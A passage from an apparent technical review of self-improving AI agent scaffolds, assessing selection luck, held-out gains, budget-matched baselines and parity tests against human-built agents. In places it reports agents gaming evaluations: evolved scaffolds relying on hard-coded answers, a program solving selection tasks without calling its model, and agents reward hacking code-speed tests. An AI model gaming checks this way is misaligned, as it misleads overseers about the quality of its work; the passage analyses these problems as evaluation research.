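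Chen and colleagues note that the loop accepts nothing when the correlation is perfect. Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation between identical runs that corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60 tasks. Using 4.3 points instead of 6.5 reduces the spurious gain to about 10 points.

In the DGM's SWE-bench run, only about half of the 80 children could still edit code and went on to the 50-task stage, which further lowers the expected fluke, to about 9 points. The leading agents were then tested on 140 more tasks. Luck on the first 60 does not carry over to new tasks, so a 9-point fluke becomes about 3 points in a score over 200. Choosing the best of the 200-task scores adds a little more luck, but far too little to explain a 30-point rise. HarnessCompass instead reruns its current best scaffold in every round before comparing it with new versions, so a scaffold can't stay on top for long because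 of one lucky score.

SICA's gain also appears under this check, though it looks smaller. The reported 53% is the highest of 16 scores on 50 tasks, one for the seed and one for each of 15 later versions. The version just before the highest-scoring one scored 27%, and the one just after scored 51%. Averaging over versions avoids picking a single lucky score. The first four versions averaged 17.5% and the last seven about 45%, which suggests a gain of about 27 points rather than 36.

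Luck is a more plausible explanation for smaller gains. MGM's 10-point gain on 60 SWE-bench tasks came from a run that created 24 new versions. If 25 equally good agents each attempted all 60 tasks, and their scores had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the best would appear to gain about 8.5 points by luck alone. This comparison is rough because the run had only 200 task evaluations, so most of its agents cannot have attempted all 60 tasks.

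Liu and colleagues also ran the MGM seed and final scaffolds with two other models on the same tasks. The final scaffold scored 16.7 points higher than the seed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 30.0 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These were new runs with new random errors, so a lucky score in the original search cannot explain the gains. The final scaffold may still be overfitted to the tasks, because it evolved on them.

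Overfitting can make the gain on selection tasks larger than luck alone would. A real loop bases its edits on the tasks its agents failed, whereas the proposals in a null loop have nothing to do with the tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point, not an upper limit.

Experimenters can also measure luck directly. In one case that Chen and colleagues cite, researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates from the Athanor system. The first score was higher than the average of the later ones for 19 candidates, while chance alone would produce this for about half. Experimenters can also run the whole loop with shuffled feedback, so that its edits are based on no useful information, and measure the gain that still appears.

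### Gains on held-out tasks

The HarnessCompass experiment most cleanly measures how much of a gain carries over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly drew 50 selection tasks from SWE-bench Verified and held out the other 450. HarnessCompass gained 12.0 points on the selection tasks and 8.8 on the held-out tasks (51.6% to 60.4%). An earlier method, AHE, run from the same starting agent, gained 9.0 points on the selection tasks but only 3.1 on the held-out tasks. About a quarter of HarnessCompass's gain did not carry over, compared with about two-thirds of AHE's.

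Selection scores can also favour the wrong version of a method. HarnessCompass includes a step in which the agent reports where its scaffold got in the way. When Zhang and colleagues added this step to a simpler version of the method, the score on the selection tasks rose from 62.0% to 66.0%, while the held-out score fell from 58.4% to 55.8%. The fall is small enough to be noise, but the 4-point gain on the selection tasks did not appear on the held-out tasks. Adding a later step that merges edits more carefully raised the held-out score to 60.4% and left the selection score at 66.0%.

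HGM gained 8.2 points over its starting agent on the tasks used in its run, but only 5.3 points on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that were new to it. That is about 11 more tasks solved, which supports the claim that HGM improved on its starting agent but leaves the size of the improvement uncertain.

The DGM's best held-out evidence comes from testing its agents on benchmarks they did not evolve on. Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent on SWE-bench and then ran it on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9% of the tasks against the seed's 14.2%. An agent evolved on Polyglot itself solved only slightly more, 30.7%, so most of the improvement was not specific to one benchmark. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the Polyglot agent solving 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks against the seed's 20.0%. That difference is about nine tasks in 200 and could be noise.

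On Polyglot, the DGM gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection (14.0% to 38.0%) and 16.5 points on all 225. If the final agent again solved 38% of those 50 when it took the full benchmark, it solved about 29% of the other 175, roughly 14 points more than the seed agent. That would still be an improvement over the seed, though a little over half as large as the gain on the selection tasks.

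The Mendel Gödel Machine shows the largest drop in gain. On its Polyglot selection tasks, it rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, a gain of 42.4 points. Liu and colleagues then froze the scaffold and tested it on subsets of two other benchmarks. The scaffold gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro (16.7% to 26.7%) and 13.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual (41.7% to 55.0%), which covers projects in many programming languages. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per subset, which would make the gains six and eight tasks. Either gain could be partly luck, but together they are fairly good evidence that the scaffold improved.

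At least some of the missing 30 points or so reflected real improvement. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual require repairs to large existing projects, while Polyglot consists of short exercises, and changes that help with exercises may matter less for repairs. Liu and colleagues also report that an evaluation on the full Polyglot benchmark confirmed the improvement there. The scaffold seems to have become much better at Polyglot exercises and somewhat better at repairing projects, so the size of the gain depends on which tasks the claim is about.

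In the same experiment, an HGM run from the same seed gained 27.1 points on the Polyglot tasks used for selection. Its final scaffold scored 3.4 points below the seed on SWE-bench Pro and 1.6 points above it on SWE-bench Multilingual. The run therefore provides no good evidence that its final scaffold was better than even the seed at repairing real projects.

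## Whether the self-improvement loop caused the gain

Even if a final agent is clearly better than its seed on held-out tasks, the self-improvement loop may have caused little of the gain. The run cost money, and the final agent may also spend more on each task than the seed did, so the extra spending could explain the improvement. Showing that the loop caused the gain requires a baseline that uses the same resources without the loop, which Chen and colleagues call a budget-matched comparator. Only a minority of the studies in their census have one.

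"Matched" can mean several things, because a project uses resources once to search for a better agent and again each time that agent works on a task.

| Budget held equal | Baseline | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Inference per task | The seed, with as many attempts or tokens per task as the final agent | Is the final agent better, or only more expensive? |
| Search | Many scaffolds proposed independently, with the best one kept | Does the loop beat other uses of the money? |
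| Total cost | The seed, with or without extra attempts, on every task the agent will ever handle | Was the run worth its price? |

### More attempts per task

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The seed agent always solves 20 of them, never solves 30, and has a 40% chance per attempt on each of the other 50, so its expected score is 40%. A self-improvement loop then adds a single routine, which makes five attempts at each task and has a model choose one of the resulting patches. When some attempts work and others don't, the model picks a working one 90% of the time. On each of the 50 uncertain tasks, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Because the model sometimes picks a failing patch, the agent solves about 83% of these tasks. Its expected score rises to about 62%, a gain of 22 points.

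The seed also scores 62%, matching the final agent, if it gets five attempts and the same model chooses among them. The loop literally caused the gain, since it wrote the routine, but the same gain was available without a search by running the seed five times and having the model choose.

Suppose the loop had also found a better editor, which raises the chance of success on the uncertain tasks from 40% to 50%. With one attempt per task, the new scaffold scores 45% and the seed 40%. With five attempts each, they score 64% and 62%. The editor's benefit shrinks from 5 points to 2 because repeated attempts already solve many of the tasks it would have helped with. Comparing the scaffolds at a single matched budget may therefore not be enough to show how much the editor helps.

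In symbols, let U(a, b) be agent a's expected score when it spends b on each task. If the seed spends b_s and the final agent b_f, then

U(f, b_f) − U(s, b_s) = [U(s, b_f) − U(s, b_s)] + [U(f, b_f) − U(s, b_f)]

The left-hand bracket is the seed's gain from extra spending, and the right-hand bracket is the new scaffold's added gain at equal spending. The DGM's final agent has a routine much like the one in the invented example, so splitting its 30-point gain into these two parts would require running the seed with the same number of attempts and the same method of choosing among them.

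Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split gains this way for 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. For instance, if an evolved scaffold called the model ten times as often as the seed, they could run the seed ten times per task and take a majority vote. They also disabled any shortcuts they found in the evolved scaffold, such as hard-coded answers, and measured how far its score fell. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain on the selection tasks, extra computation explained 14% of the gain on average and shortcuts explained 54%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on general improvement.

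The share of the gain due to computation varied widely. On CREATE, a creativity test that rewards larger pools of good answers, computation accounted for 49%, 75% and 100% of the three significant gains. On SWE-bench Verified, it never accounted for more than 23%. Even there, the rest of the gain was not always improvement. Two scaffolds scored below the seed on held-out tasks even though none of their gain was due to computation.

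The model that does the improving is also a resource. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the scaffold of a 0.8-billion-parameter model for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The resulting 503-line program solved every selection task without calling the small model. A fair comparison would be with a program that Opus 4.8 wrote in a single attempt, without the loop.

Evolved agents may also score higher partly because they use more tokens. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds on legal tasks and then tested them on three other benchmarks of professional work. The seed averaged 39.7 on those benchmarks and used 1.56 million tokens per attempt at the legal tasks. Ordinary evolution averaged 40.3 and used 3.80 million. Their own method, which accepts a scaffold that uses more tokens only if the score rises enough to justify them, averaged 43.6 and used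 2.42 million. That is fewer tokens than ordinary evolution used, but still 55% more than the seed. The seed was not given those extra tokens, so we don't know how much of the 3.9-point gain they account for.

### Searching without a loop

An experimenter can have a model propose scaffolds independently, with the same search budget as the loop, and keep the best one. The model makes each proposal without information from the others, so if the loop does better, its advantage comes from feedback and from building on earlier versions.

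El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, ran this comparison on four question-answering datasets, starting from a library of seven agents. The best agent in the library averaged 49.0 on held-out questions. When the designing model was given all its earlier designs and their scores, its best agent averaged 52.2. When it was given only the original seven, so that its proposals were independent of one another, the average was 55.9. Giving it the seven best designs so far produced 55.2. The search helped, but building on earlier designs did no better than proposing new ones independently, and giving the model its whole history may have lowered the scores. These are averages over three runs, and on some datasets the runs differed by several points.

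Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found much the same when they searched for scaffolds that help GPT-4.1 nano solve competition mathematics. Fifty independent proposals yielded a scaffold about as good as the one from ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system that evaluated about 60; ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of winning a single comparison between the two. Both did worse than a simple majority vote over five or ten of the model's answers to the same question, which needs no search. The scaffold chosen from independent proposals matched the ten-answer vote only when Gideoni and colleagues scored the leading candidates more carefully before choosing.

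A loop may need a longer run before its feedback helps. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the scaffolds that two models evolved improved steadily as the time limit rose from 24 to 48 hours. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compared several methods, and the one with the largest search budget, 24 times the smallest, did not produce the best scaffolds. Two of the methods ended below the seed scaffold in 12 of their 24 combined tests. The *Evo-Bench* result is better evidence about the effect of running one loop for longer, because the method stayed the same. It still isn't evidence that loops work better than sampling, because the best of a set of independent proposals also tends to improve as the set grows.

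### Shuffled feedback

In a shuffled-feedback control, the improver receives logs or scores from other tasks or versions, with the format and compute unchanged. The difference in held-out task performance between the real and shuffled runs is how much the content of the feedback contributed.

The result of a shuffled-feedback control depends on which feedback the experimenter shuffles. If the improver sees shuffled logs but true scores still decide which versions are kept, the control measures the effect of uninformed edits plus accurate selection, which can produce real progress. If the scores are shuffled too, any gain in those scores is spurious.

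A related control withholds feedback. *Improving the Improver* (2026) describes a medical agent that predicts patients' survival, scored by the percentage of patient pairs it puts in the right order. The starting agent scored 59.1 on held-out patients, and the full method reached 65.4. With the same evaluation budget, the method reached only 60.2 without the record of earlier changes and 60.6 without the analysis of current errors. Most of the gain depended on the feedback, unlike in the scaffold searches above. Withholding is a slightly weaker control than shuffling because it changes the length and form of the improver's input as well as its content.

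*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) argues that such whole-run tests are unreliable because removing feedback early changes every later version of the program. Its experiments instead freeze the program at chosen points and add or withhold feedback for a single planning decision. This shows more cleanly how feedback affects that decision, but it doesn't show how much feedback adds to the final score.

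A control can also leave out the improvement step. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model's weights on its own answers and ran the same tests on an untrained copy. They counted a problem as learned if a model failed all 128 attempts before training and solved it at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. The untrained copy appeared to learn 7 of the 25 problems it had first failed, or 28%. Over many repeats of this comparison, its rate ranged from 0% to 36%. Three runs of self-training by majority vote scored 17%, 19% and 36%, so this measure could not distinguish them from no training. Training on a stronger model's answers gave 55% to 67%, well above the untrained copy's range.

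### The July 2026 harness study

The most direct test of evolved scaffolds against sampling comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, a different group from the one behind HGM. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same scaffold, whose only tool was a shell, and had a budget of five attempts per task:

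- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and chooses one.
- Sequential refinement shows each attempt a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution rewrites one shared scaffold after each pass through all the tasks. The loop is AHE, without the component that fetches ready-made scaffolds from outside.
- Harness scaling rewrites the scaffold separately for each task, after each attempt.

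The matched resource is therefore the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues did not count the resources used to rewrite the scaffold, which they describe as very small by comparison. Including them would only weaken the case for evolution.

They ran the comparison with and without access to the tasks' tests. When a model had access, the test results guided its revisions and showed whether an attempt had succeeded. Otherwise, the model had to judge its own attempts. The table gives averages over the three models, each run twice.

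| Method | Without tests (%) | With tests, solved at least once in five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, one attempt | 68.2 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, evolution did slightly worse than the unchanged seed, mainly because GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, it trailed parallel sampling by 3 points on average, but nearly all of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 64.6% with evolution and 74.1% with sampling. Evolution was 1.6 points behind with Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.2 points ahead with GPT-5.4. These results are good evidence that evolution had no advantage over sampling here, but much weaker evidence that it was worse. Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 still gave evolution no advantage.

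The paper also compares single answers when tests are available, where parallel sampling scores 82.0% and evolution 69.7%. This comparison is less even because parallel sampling used the tests to pick its answer from five attempts, while the evolved scaffold made one fresh attempt.

Wang and colleagues tested whether evolved scaffolds help on new tasks. They evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose among them, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. This result is imprecise because there were so few tasks. If the noise is like that measured by Bjarnason and colleagues, the average difference has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the test could easily have missed a true gain of 5 points.

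Later experiments partly support this. In those by Xia and colleagues, AHE's scaffold averaged 39.2 on the three unseen benchmarks, half a point below the seed, and used more than twice as many tokens. But a scaffold that their own method evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 82.0% to 83.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and AHE gained 3.1 points on held-out SWE-bench tasks in the HarnessCompass experiment. Some evolved scaffolds therefore seem to give modest gains on tasks they were not evolved on.

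*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested its self-improvement loop on tasks separate from those the loop learned from, and counted the loop's task runs against a fixed budget. The score rose from 64.3% to 68.3% when the loop had 200 tasks to learn from instead of 40. But the paper lists comparisons only with the initial scaffold and other evolution methods, not with repeated sampling, so these results don't show whether the loop beats sampling.

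### Where evolution won

Wang and colleagues suspected that evolution could add little on Terminal-Bench, because a shell is enough for most tasks that current models can solve. They therefore compared harness scaling with sequential refinement on long games with unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback, this time starting from well-engineered scaffolds.

On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where agents must work out the rules and the goal, the score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, both gains of about 80% over the baseline. On five EdgeBench strategy and simulation games, with 12-hour runs, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, a gain of about 11% overall.

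One ARC-AGI-3 game shows how a new tool can help. GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the size of the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared symbols pixel by pixel, and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

The 80% figure depends partly on how ARC-AGI-3 is scored. The benchmark squares the ratio of human to agent actions on each level, which magnifies gains in efficiency. The average number of levels cleared per game rose by less, about 37% with both models (from 4.5 to 6.2 with Opus 4.8 and from 3.5 to 4.8 with Terra). The baseline also had its note-keeping switched off. Compared with a version that could keep notes, the full method's lead was 31% with Opus 4.8 and 47% with Terra. The budget of 2,000 game actions also didn't count reasoning or calls to the agent's own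 tools, so the higher-scoring agents may have used more tokens.

The EdgeBench runs were matched more strictly, with equal time, but with GPT-5.4 most of the gain came from a single theme-park game, and results on two of the five games were slightly worse. The ARC-AGI-3 gains are still too large and widespread to dismiss. They show that rewriting the scaffold can be a good way to work on one hard problem, though each scaffold was built for a single game and nobody tested it on another.

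### When a search pays for itself

Defenders of evolution can object that sampling costs money on every task, whereas finding a better scaffold costs money only once. A comparison confined to the tasks used in the search includes the full cost of that search but leaves out any savings on later tasks.

How much this matters depends on the number of later tasks. Let C be the cost of the search, q_f the final agent's cost per task and q_b the baseline's. If both solve the same share of tasks, the search has paid for itself after

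N = C / (q_b − q_f)

tasks. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, five passes through 89 tasks come to 445 attempts. An evolved scaffold that did as well in one attempt as the seed does in five would save four attempts per task, and would recover the cost of the search after about 111 new tasks. The objection would be decisive if evolved scaffolds were that good. They would not even need to match the 82.0%, because users rarely have hidden tests for new tasks, and without tests sampling added only 4.1 points. But the evolved scaffolds showed no gain on the held-out tasks, so there was nothing to set against the cost.

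The DGM's search cost about $22,000, and running an agent cost about $5.80 per task. If the final agent matched the results of five attempts by the seed agent and cost no more than one of those attempts, the search would pay for itself after about 940 tasks. If the final agent cost three times as much as one seed attempt because it makes repeated attempts itself, breaking even would take about 1,900 tasks. If it cost five times as much, the search would never pay for itself.

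When the agents solve different shares of tasks, p_f and p_b, one can compare the cost per solved task instead. The final agent becomes cheaper after

N = C / (q_b × p_f / p_b − q_f)

tasks, provided the denominator is positive. With the DGM's scores of 20% and 50% and equal running costs, this gives about 2,500 tasks. If the final agent costs 2.5 times as much per task as the seed, the search never pays.

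El and colleagues made this calculation with measured costs. On two of their four datasets, the best designed agent became cheaper per correct answer than the best agent in the original library after about 15,000 questions. On the other two it never did, because the designed agents cost more to run and their gains in accuracy were too small to offset the extra cost. The calculation gives every correct answer equal value, so it undervalues an agent that solves tasks the baseline could not solve no matter how much was spent on running it.

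## Parity with agents built by people

A self-improvement run may improve its seed a great deal without producing an agent as good as one that engineers have built. The parity claim, U(f) ≥ U(h) − d, compares the run's agent with the engineered one. Papers often call parity "human-level" performance, which is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues call HGM's result human-level because its agent scores about as well as coding agents that people designed, not because it programs as well as a person.

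### What both sides need to share

The human-built agent h has to be a specific version of a named agent, because "human-designed agents" in general have no score. It also has to run on the same model as the self-improved agent. The DGM's final scaffold solved between 33.0% and 59.5% of the same 200 tasks depending on the model, so the effect of a different model can easily be larger than the effect of a different scaffold. The two agents also need the same budget per task and the same tasks, ideally ones that neither side has tuned on.

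Comparable tuning is harder to arrange. A loop may adjust its scaffold over thousands of test runs with one model. If engineers wrote the human-built agent's scaffold for another model and nobody has adjusted it since, the loop's agent has an advantage that has little to do with who designed it. An experimenter could tune the human-built agent over a similar number of test runs, or test both agents on a model that neither was tuned for.

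Experimenters have to fix the margin d before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, an experimenter whose agent turns out to be 3 points behind can choose a margin of 4 and claim parity.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

An ordinary significance test assumes that two agents are equally good and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the agents may be equal, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose a human-built agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and the final agent solves 8. The final agent is 20 percentage points behind, but the difference is not significant. If such a result counted as evidence of parity, testing on fewer tasks would make parity easier to claim.

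Medical researchers have often made the mistake of claiming that two treatments are equivalent after a test for a difference came out non-significant. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. Of these, 67% made this mistake, and only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary set in advance.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the final agent is worse by at least the margin,

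U(f) ≤ U(h) − d

and parity counts as shown only if the data contradict that. In practice, one computes a 90% confidence interval for U(f) − U(h) and checks that its lower end is above −d. The interval leaves 5% in each tail, so this amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level. Small experiments produce wide intervals and usually fail.

Equivalence is a stricter claim, that the final agent is neither worse nor better by more than d. The standard method is two one-sided tests, which *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* traces to Schuirmann, Anderson and Hauck, and Rocke. One test must reject "worse by more than d" and the other "better by more than d", which happens when the whole 90% interval lies between −d and d. According to *Through the looking glass*, drug makers use equivalence trials to show that a generic drug is biologically the same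 as the original. A parity claim allows the final agent to be better by any amount, so it needs only the test against "worse by more than d".

The difference between two agents can be statistically significant and still small enough to fall within an equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 language models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. A sensitive test detected a difference between the languages for four models, but the difference was never more than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

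Experiments in agent research tend to be small, which can make parity hard to establish. *Stateful CARS* (2026) set a parity margin of 10 points in advance and tested six variants of an agent on 15 tasks. Four failed to show parity only because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants of one configuration scored 13.3 points below and 13.3 points above the agent they were compared with, a difference of two tasks in each case.

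### Choosing the margin

One way to set the margin for parity is to ask how large a deficit would matter to someone choosing between the agents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compared scaffolds on safety benchmarks, used 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of its 12 comparisons met that standard. The importance of a given margin also depends on the human-built agent's score. A 2-point deficit means 4% more failures if that agent solves half the tasks, but 40% more if it solves 95%.

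The margin can also come from the claim being tested. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tested whether one mechanism in a multi-agent system contributed anything, and based its margin on the 2.8-point gain that the system's developers had claimed for that mechanism. The gains on individual tasks would not have been a suitable basis because some were tiny and others were negative.

Drug trials also limit how large the margin can be. If it is too generous, a new drug that counts as "not much worse" than the standard one may be no better than a placebo. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* therefore recommends a margin below the standard drug's smallest plausible advantage over a placebo, taken as the lower end of the 95% interval for that advantage. In a self-improvement experiment, the human-built agent corresponds to the standard drug and the seed to the placebo. If h is 5 points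 above the seed, with a 95% interval from 2 to 8, the margin d should be less than 2. If d were 6, an unimproved seed could pass.

### HGM and SWE-agent

HGM's comparison with SWE-agent is the best-known parity claim for a self-improving coding agent. Wang and colleagues evolved their agent on SWE-bench Verified and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, which shares 93 of its 300 tasks with Verified. Converted from percentages into tasks solved, the results are:

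| Agent and model | All 300 | 93 shared with Verified | 207 new to HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGM's seed, GPT-5 mini | 132 | 60 | 72 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 143 | 61 | 82 |
| HGM's final agent, GPT-5 mini | 147 | 64 | 83 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 170 | 70 | 100 |
| HGM's final agent, GPT-5 | 171 | 72 | 99 |

With GPT-5 mini, HGM's agent solves four more tasks than the human-built agent on the full set, but only one more when the tasks it evolved on are excluded. With GPT-5, it solves one more on the full set and one fewer with those tasks excluded.

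The abstract's "human-level" claim comes from the GPT-5 result, which compares scaffolds running on different models. The SWE-agent entry ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and was the best of the leaderboard entries that the benchmark's maintainers had checked. The two combinations of scaffold and model did about equally well, but a better model may have made up for a worse scaffold in either combination.

The GPT-5 mini comparison does run both agents on the same model. No checked SWE-agent entry with GPT-5 mini existed, so Wang and colleagues took the entry built for Claude 4 Sonnet and changed only the model. HGM's search, by contrast, had used 8,000 task evaluations with GPT-5 mini. Adjusting SWE-agent even slightly to its new model could have reversed HGM's one-task lead. Wang and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but they give no token counts or costs per task for either agent.

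The precision of the result depends on whether one pairs the tasks. If one treats the two scores on all 300 tasks as independent, the 95% interval for their difference is about ±8 points. But both agents tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, and a paired analysis removes that shared variation. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, it is valid only if both agents ran on the same tasks, which they did here. Let b be the share of tasks that only the final agent solves and c the share that only the human-built agent solves. The estimated difference is b − c, and its standard error over n tasks is

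√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

Wang and colleagues do not report b and c separately. If exactly one of the agents succeeds on 15% of tasks, the 95% interval narrows to ±4.4 points. The 90% interval then runs from −2.3 to 5.0 points, so the result would exclude a deficit of 3 points but not one of 2. On the 207 new tasks, it would exclude only deficits of about 4 points or more.

The 15% figure may be too low. With the run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two runs of the same agent would have different outcomes on about 22.5% of tasks, which makes the 95% interval on 300 tasks ±5.4 points.

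If the two agents are in fact equally good, the number of tasks that gives an 80% chance of ruling out a deficit of d is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (b + c) / d²

For a 2-point margin, this comes to about 2,300 tasks with a 15% split and about 3,500 with a 22.5% split. The full original benchmark has 2,294 tasks, according to SWE-bench, and the 500 that HGM evolved on are among them. Running each agent several times on the same tasks would also help by averaging out run-to-run noise, but it wouldn't reduce the chance variation from which tasks are in the set.

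Drug trials also put an upper limit on the margin, and no margin would meet it here because the experiment can't show that SWE-agent was better than HGM's seed. SWE-agent beat the seed by ten tasks, or 4.8 points, on the new tasks. If the two agents got different results on 15% of the tasks, the 95% interval for that lead runs from just below zero to about 10 points. HGM's agent is probably close to SWE-agent on these tasks, but its seed was already fairly close.

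### The Darwin Gödel Machine, OpenHands and Aider

The DGM's seed started much further behind. Zhang and colleagues compared the final agent with OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1, the highest-scoring open-source entry on SWE-bench Verified in April 2025 among those whose results the maintainers had reproduced. Both agents ran on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands solved 53.0% of all 500 tasks. On the 200 tasks that the DGM used, OpenHands solved 102 (51.0%), the final agent 100 and the seed 40.

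With a 15% split, the 90% interval for the difference is −5.5 to 3.5 points. That is again too wide to show parity within 2 points, but it does show parity within 6. A 6-point margin would be defensible here because it is less than a fifth of OpenHands's 31-point lead over the seed. The DGM closed nearly all of a large gap, which is better evidence of catching up with human engineering than HGM's slightly higher relative score.

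The comparison still lacks held-out tasks and a check on cost. All 200 tasks were used to select agents, so luck in selection may have added a few points to the final agent's 50%. Wang and colleagues note that engineers also tune against public benchmarks, so OpenHands's score may be too high as well, but nobody has measured by how much. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents the DGM found cost more to run than the seed, but they do not compare the final agent's cost per task with OpenHands's.

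On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues chose Aider, a popular open-source coding agent whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for over a year. The DGM's seed agent scored below Aider, and they say that the final agent "far surpasses" it. The final agent solved 38.0% of the 50 selection tasks. They show Aider's score on the same tasks only as a line on a graph, and don't state the number or the model Aider ran on in the text. Aider's public leaderboard can't be used to fill in the number, because it allows two attempts.

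A separate experiment is more convincing because it tested the agent on tasks that were not used in the search. Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent only on Polyglot's Python exercises, then tested it on the other languages, where they report that it beat Aider substantially. This result is good evidence that the DGM overtook this one product on this kind of exercise.

### AIDE² and a company's own agent

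The AIDE² result, from September 2026, includes the most extensive comparison with a human-built agent. Weco AI had developed a research agent over two years and used it in production. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco made the seed agent from AIDE, an earlier Weco agent, by removing the parts specific to machine learning and keeping its method of searching through candidate solutions. On the selection tasks, the final agent outscored the production agent, 0.778 to 0.749.

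The final agent's score benefits from selection among 99 proposals, but the production agent's score does not. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also ran the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the self-improvement run. On each benchmark, all the agents used the same model and had the same limit per run, set in steps on FML-Bench and in dollars on the other three. The table gives average scores with one standard error.

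| Benchmark | Seed | Human-built | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest optimization) | 1536 ± 33 | 1511 ± 35 | 1790 ± 9 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.722 ± 0.011 |
| WeatherBench 2 (improving a weather model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |

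Srikanth and colleagues conclude that the final agent "matches or exceeds" the human-built one on all four. That is true of the averages, but the evidence is considerably stronger for some than for others.

The final agent beats the human-built agent by 279 points on ALE-Bench, nearly eight standard errors. However, the human-built agent scored slightly below the seed on this benchmark, so two years of engineering had given it no visible advantage on contest problems. Beating it therefore shows little about how the self-improvement loop compares with engineers who were trying to do well on those problems.

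The case for parity is strongest on MLE-Bench. The human-built agent leads the seed by 0.030, and the 95% interval for that lead starts at about 0.012, the largest margin the drug-trial rule would allow. The 90% interval for the final agent's score minus the human-built agent's starts at about −0.007. This rules out a deficit as large as 0.01, so parity holds at that margin.

The result on FML-Bench narrowly fails the same test, because the interval excludes only deficits of more than 2.1 points and the largest allowable margin is about 2.0. The seed was at a slight disadvantage, because 5 of its 54 runs ended early when its prompts exceeded the model's context window. The intervals for both benchmarks are rough because each had only three runs per task.

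WeatherBench 2 has one task, which each agent attempted three times. The final agent found a good solution every time, while the human-built agent did so at most once. That suggests the final agent is more reliable, but three runs are too few to establish it.

Both agents sometimes reward hacked, which here means making a piece of code look fast in an isolated test without making it fast in real use. The final agent did this in 12 of 38 cases (32%) and the human-built agent in 15 (39%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

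What these results imply about human engineering depends on how good the human-built agent is. Srikanth and colleagues show that it scored above six other research agents on FML-Bench, including two versions of AI Scientist and the original AIDE, though they note that the margins among the leading agents are small compared with the noise. They left out AdaptiveSearch, which FML-Bench's creators introduced with the benchmark, because they wanted rivals developed independently of the benchmark. That is a fair reason, but the ranking therefore does not cover every strong agent.

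The only evidence that the human-built agent is strong comes from FML-Bench, where the final agent leads it by just 0.3 points. The final agent has large leads on ALE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, but there is no evidence that the human-built agent is strong on those benchmarks. The results therefore support the claim that the final agent matches a good research agent more strongly than the claim that it outperforms one.

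The company's developers presumably know how to run their own agent properly, so comparing against it avoids the doubts about SWE-agent's configuration. But the company has an interest in showing that its product is strong and that its new method improves on it, and no outside group chose the production agent for the comparison. The production agent also has to stay compatible with existing product features, a constraint the final agent did not have.

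The human-built agent also ran the loop and wrote every revision to the seed, which was a simpler agent from the same family of designs. The revised seed did at least as well as the human-built agent, but this does not show that a machine can catch up with engineers from nothing.

### Evo-Bench's human-built baseline

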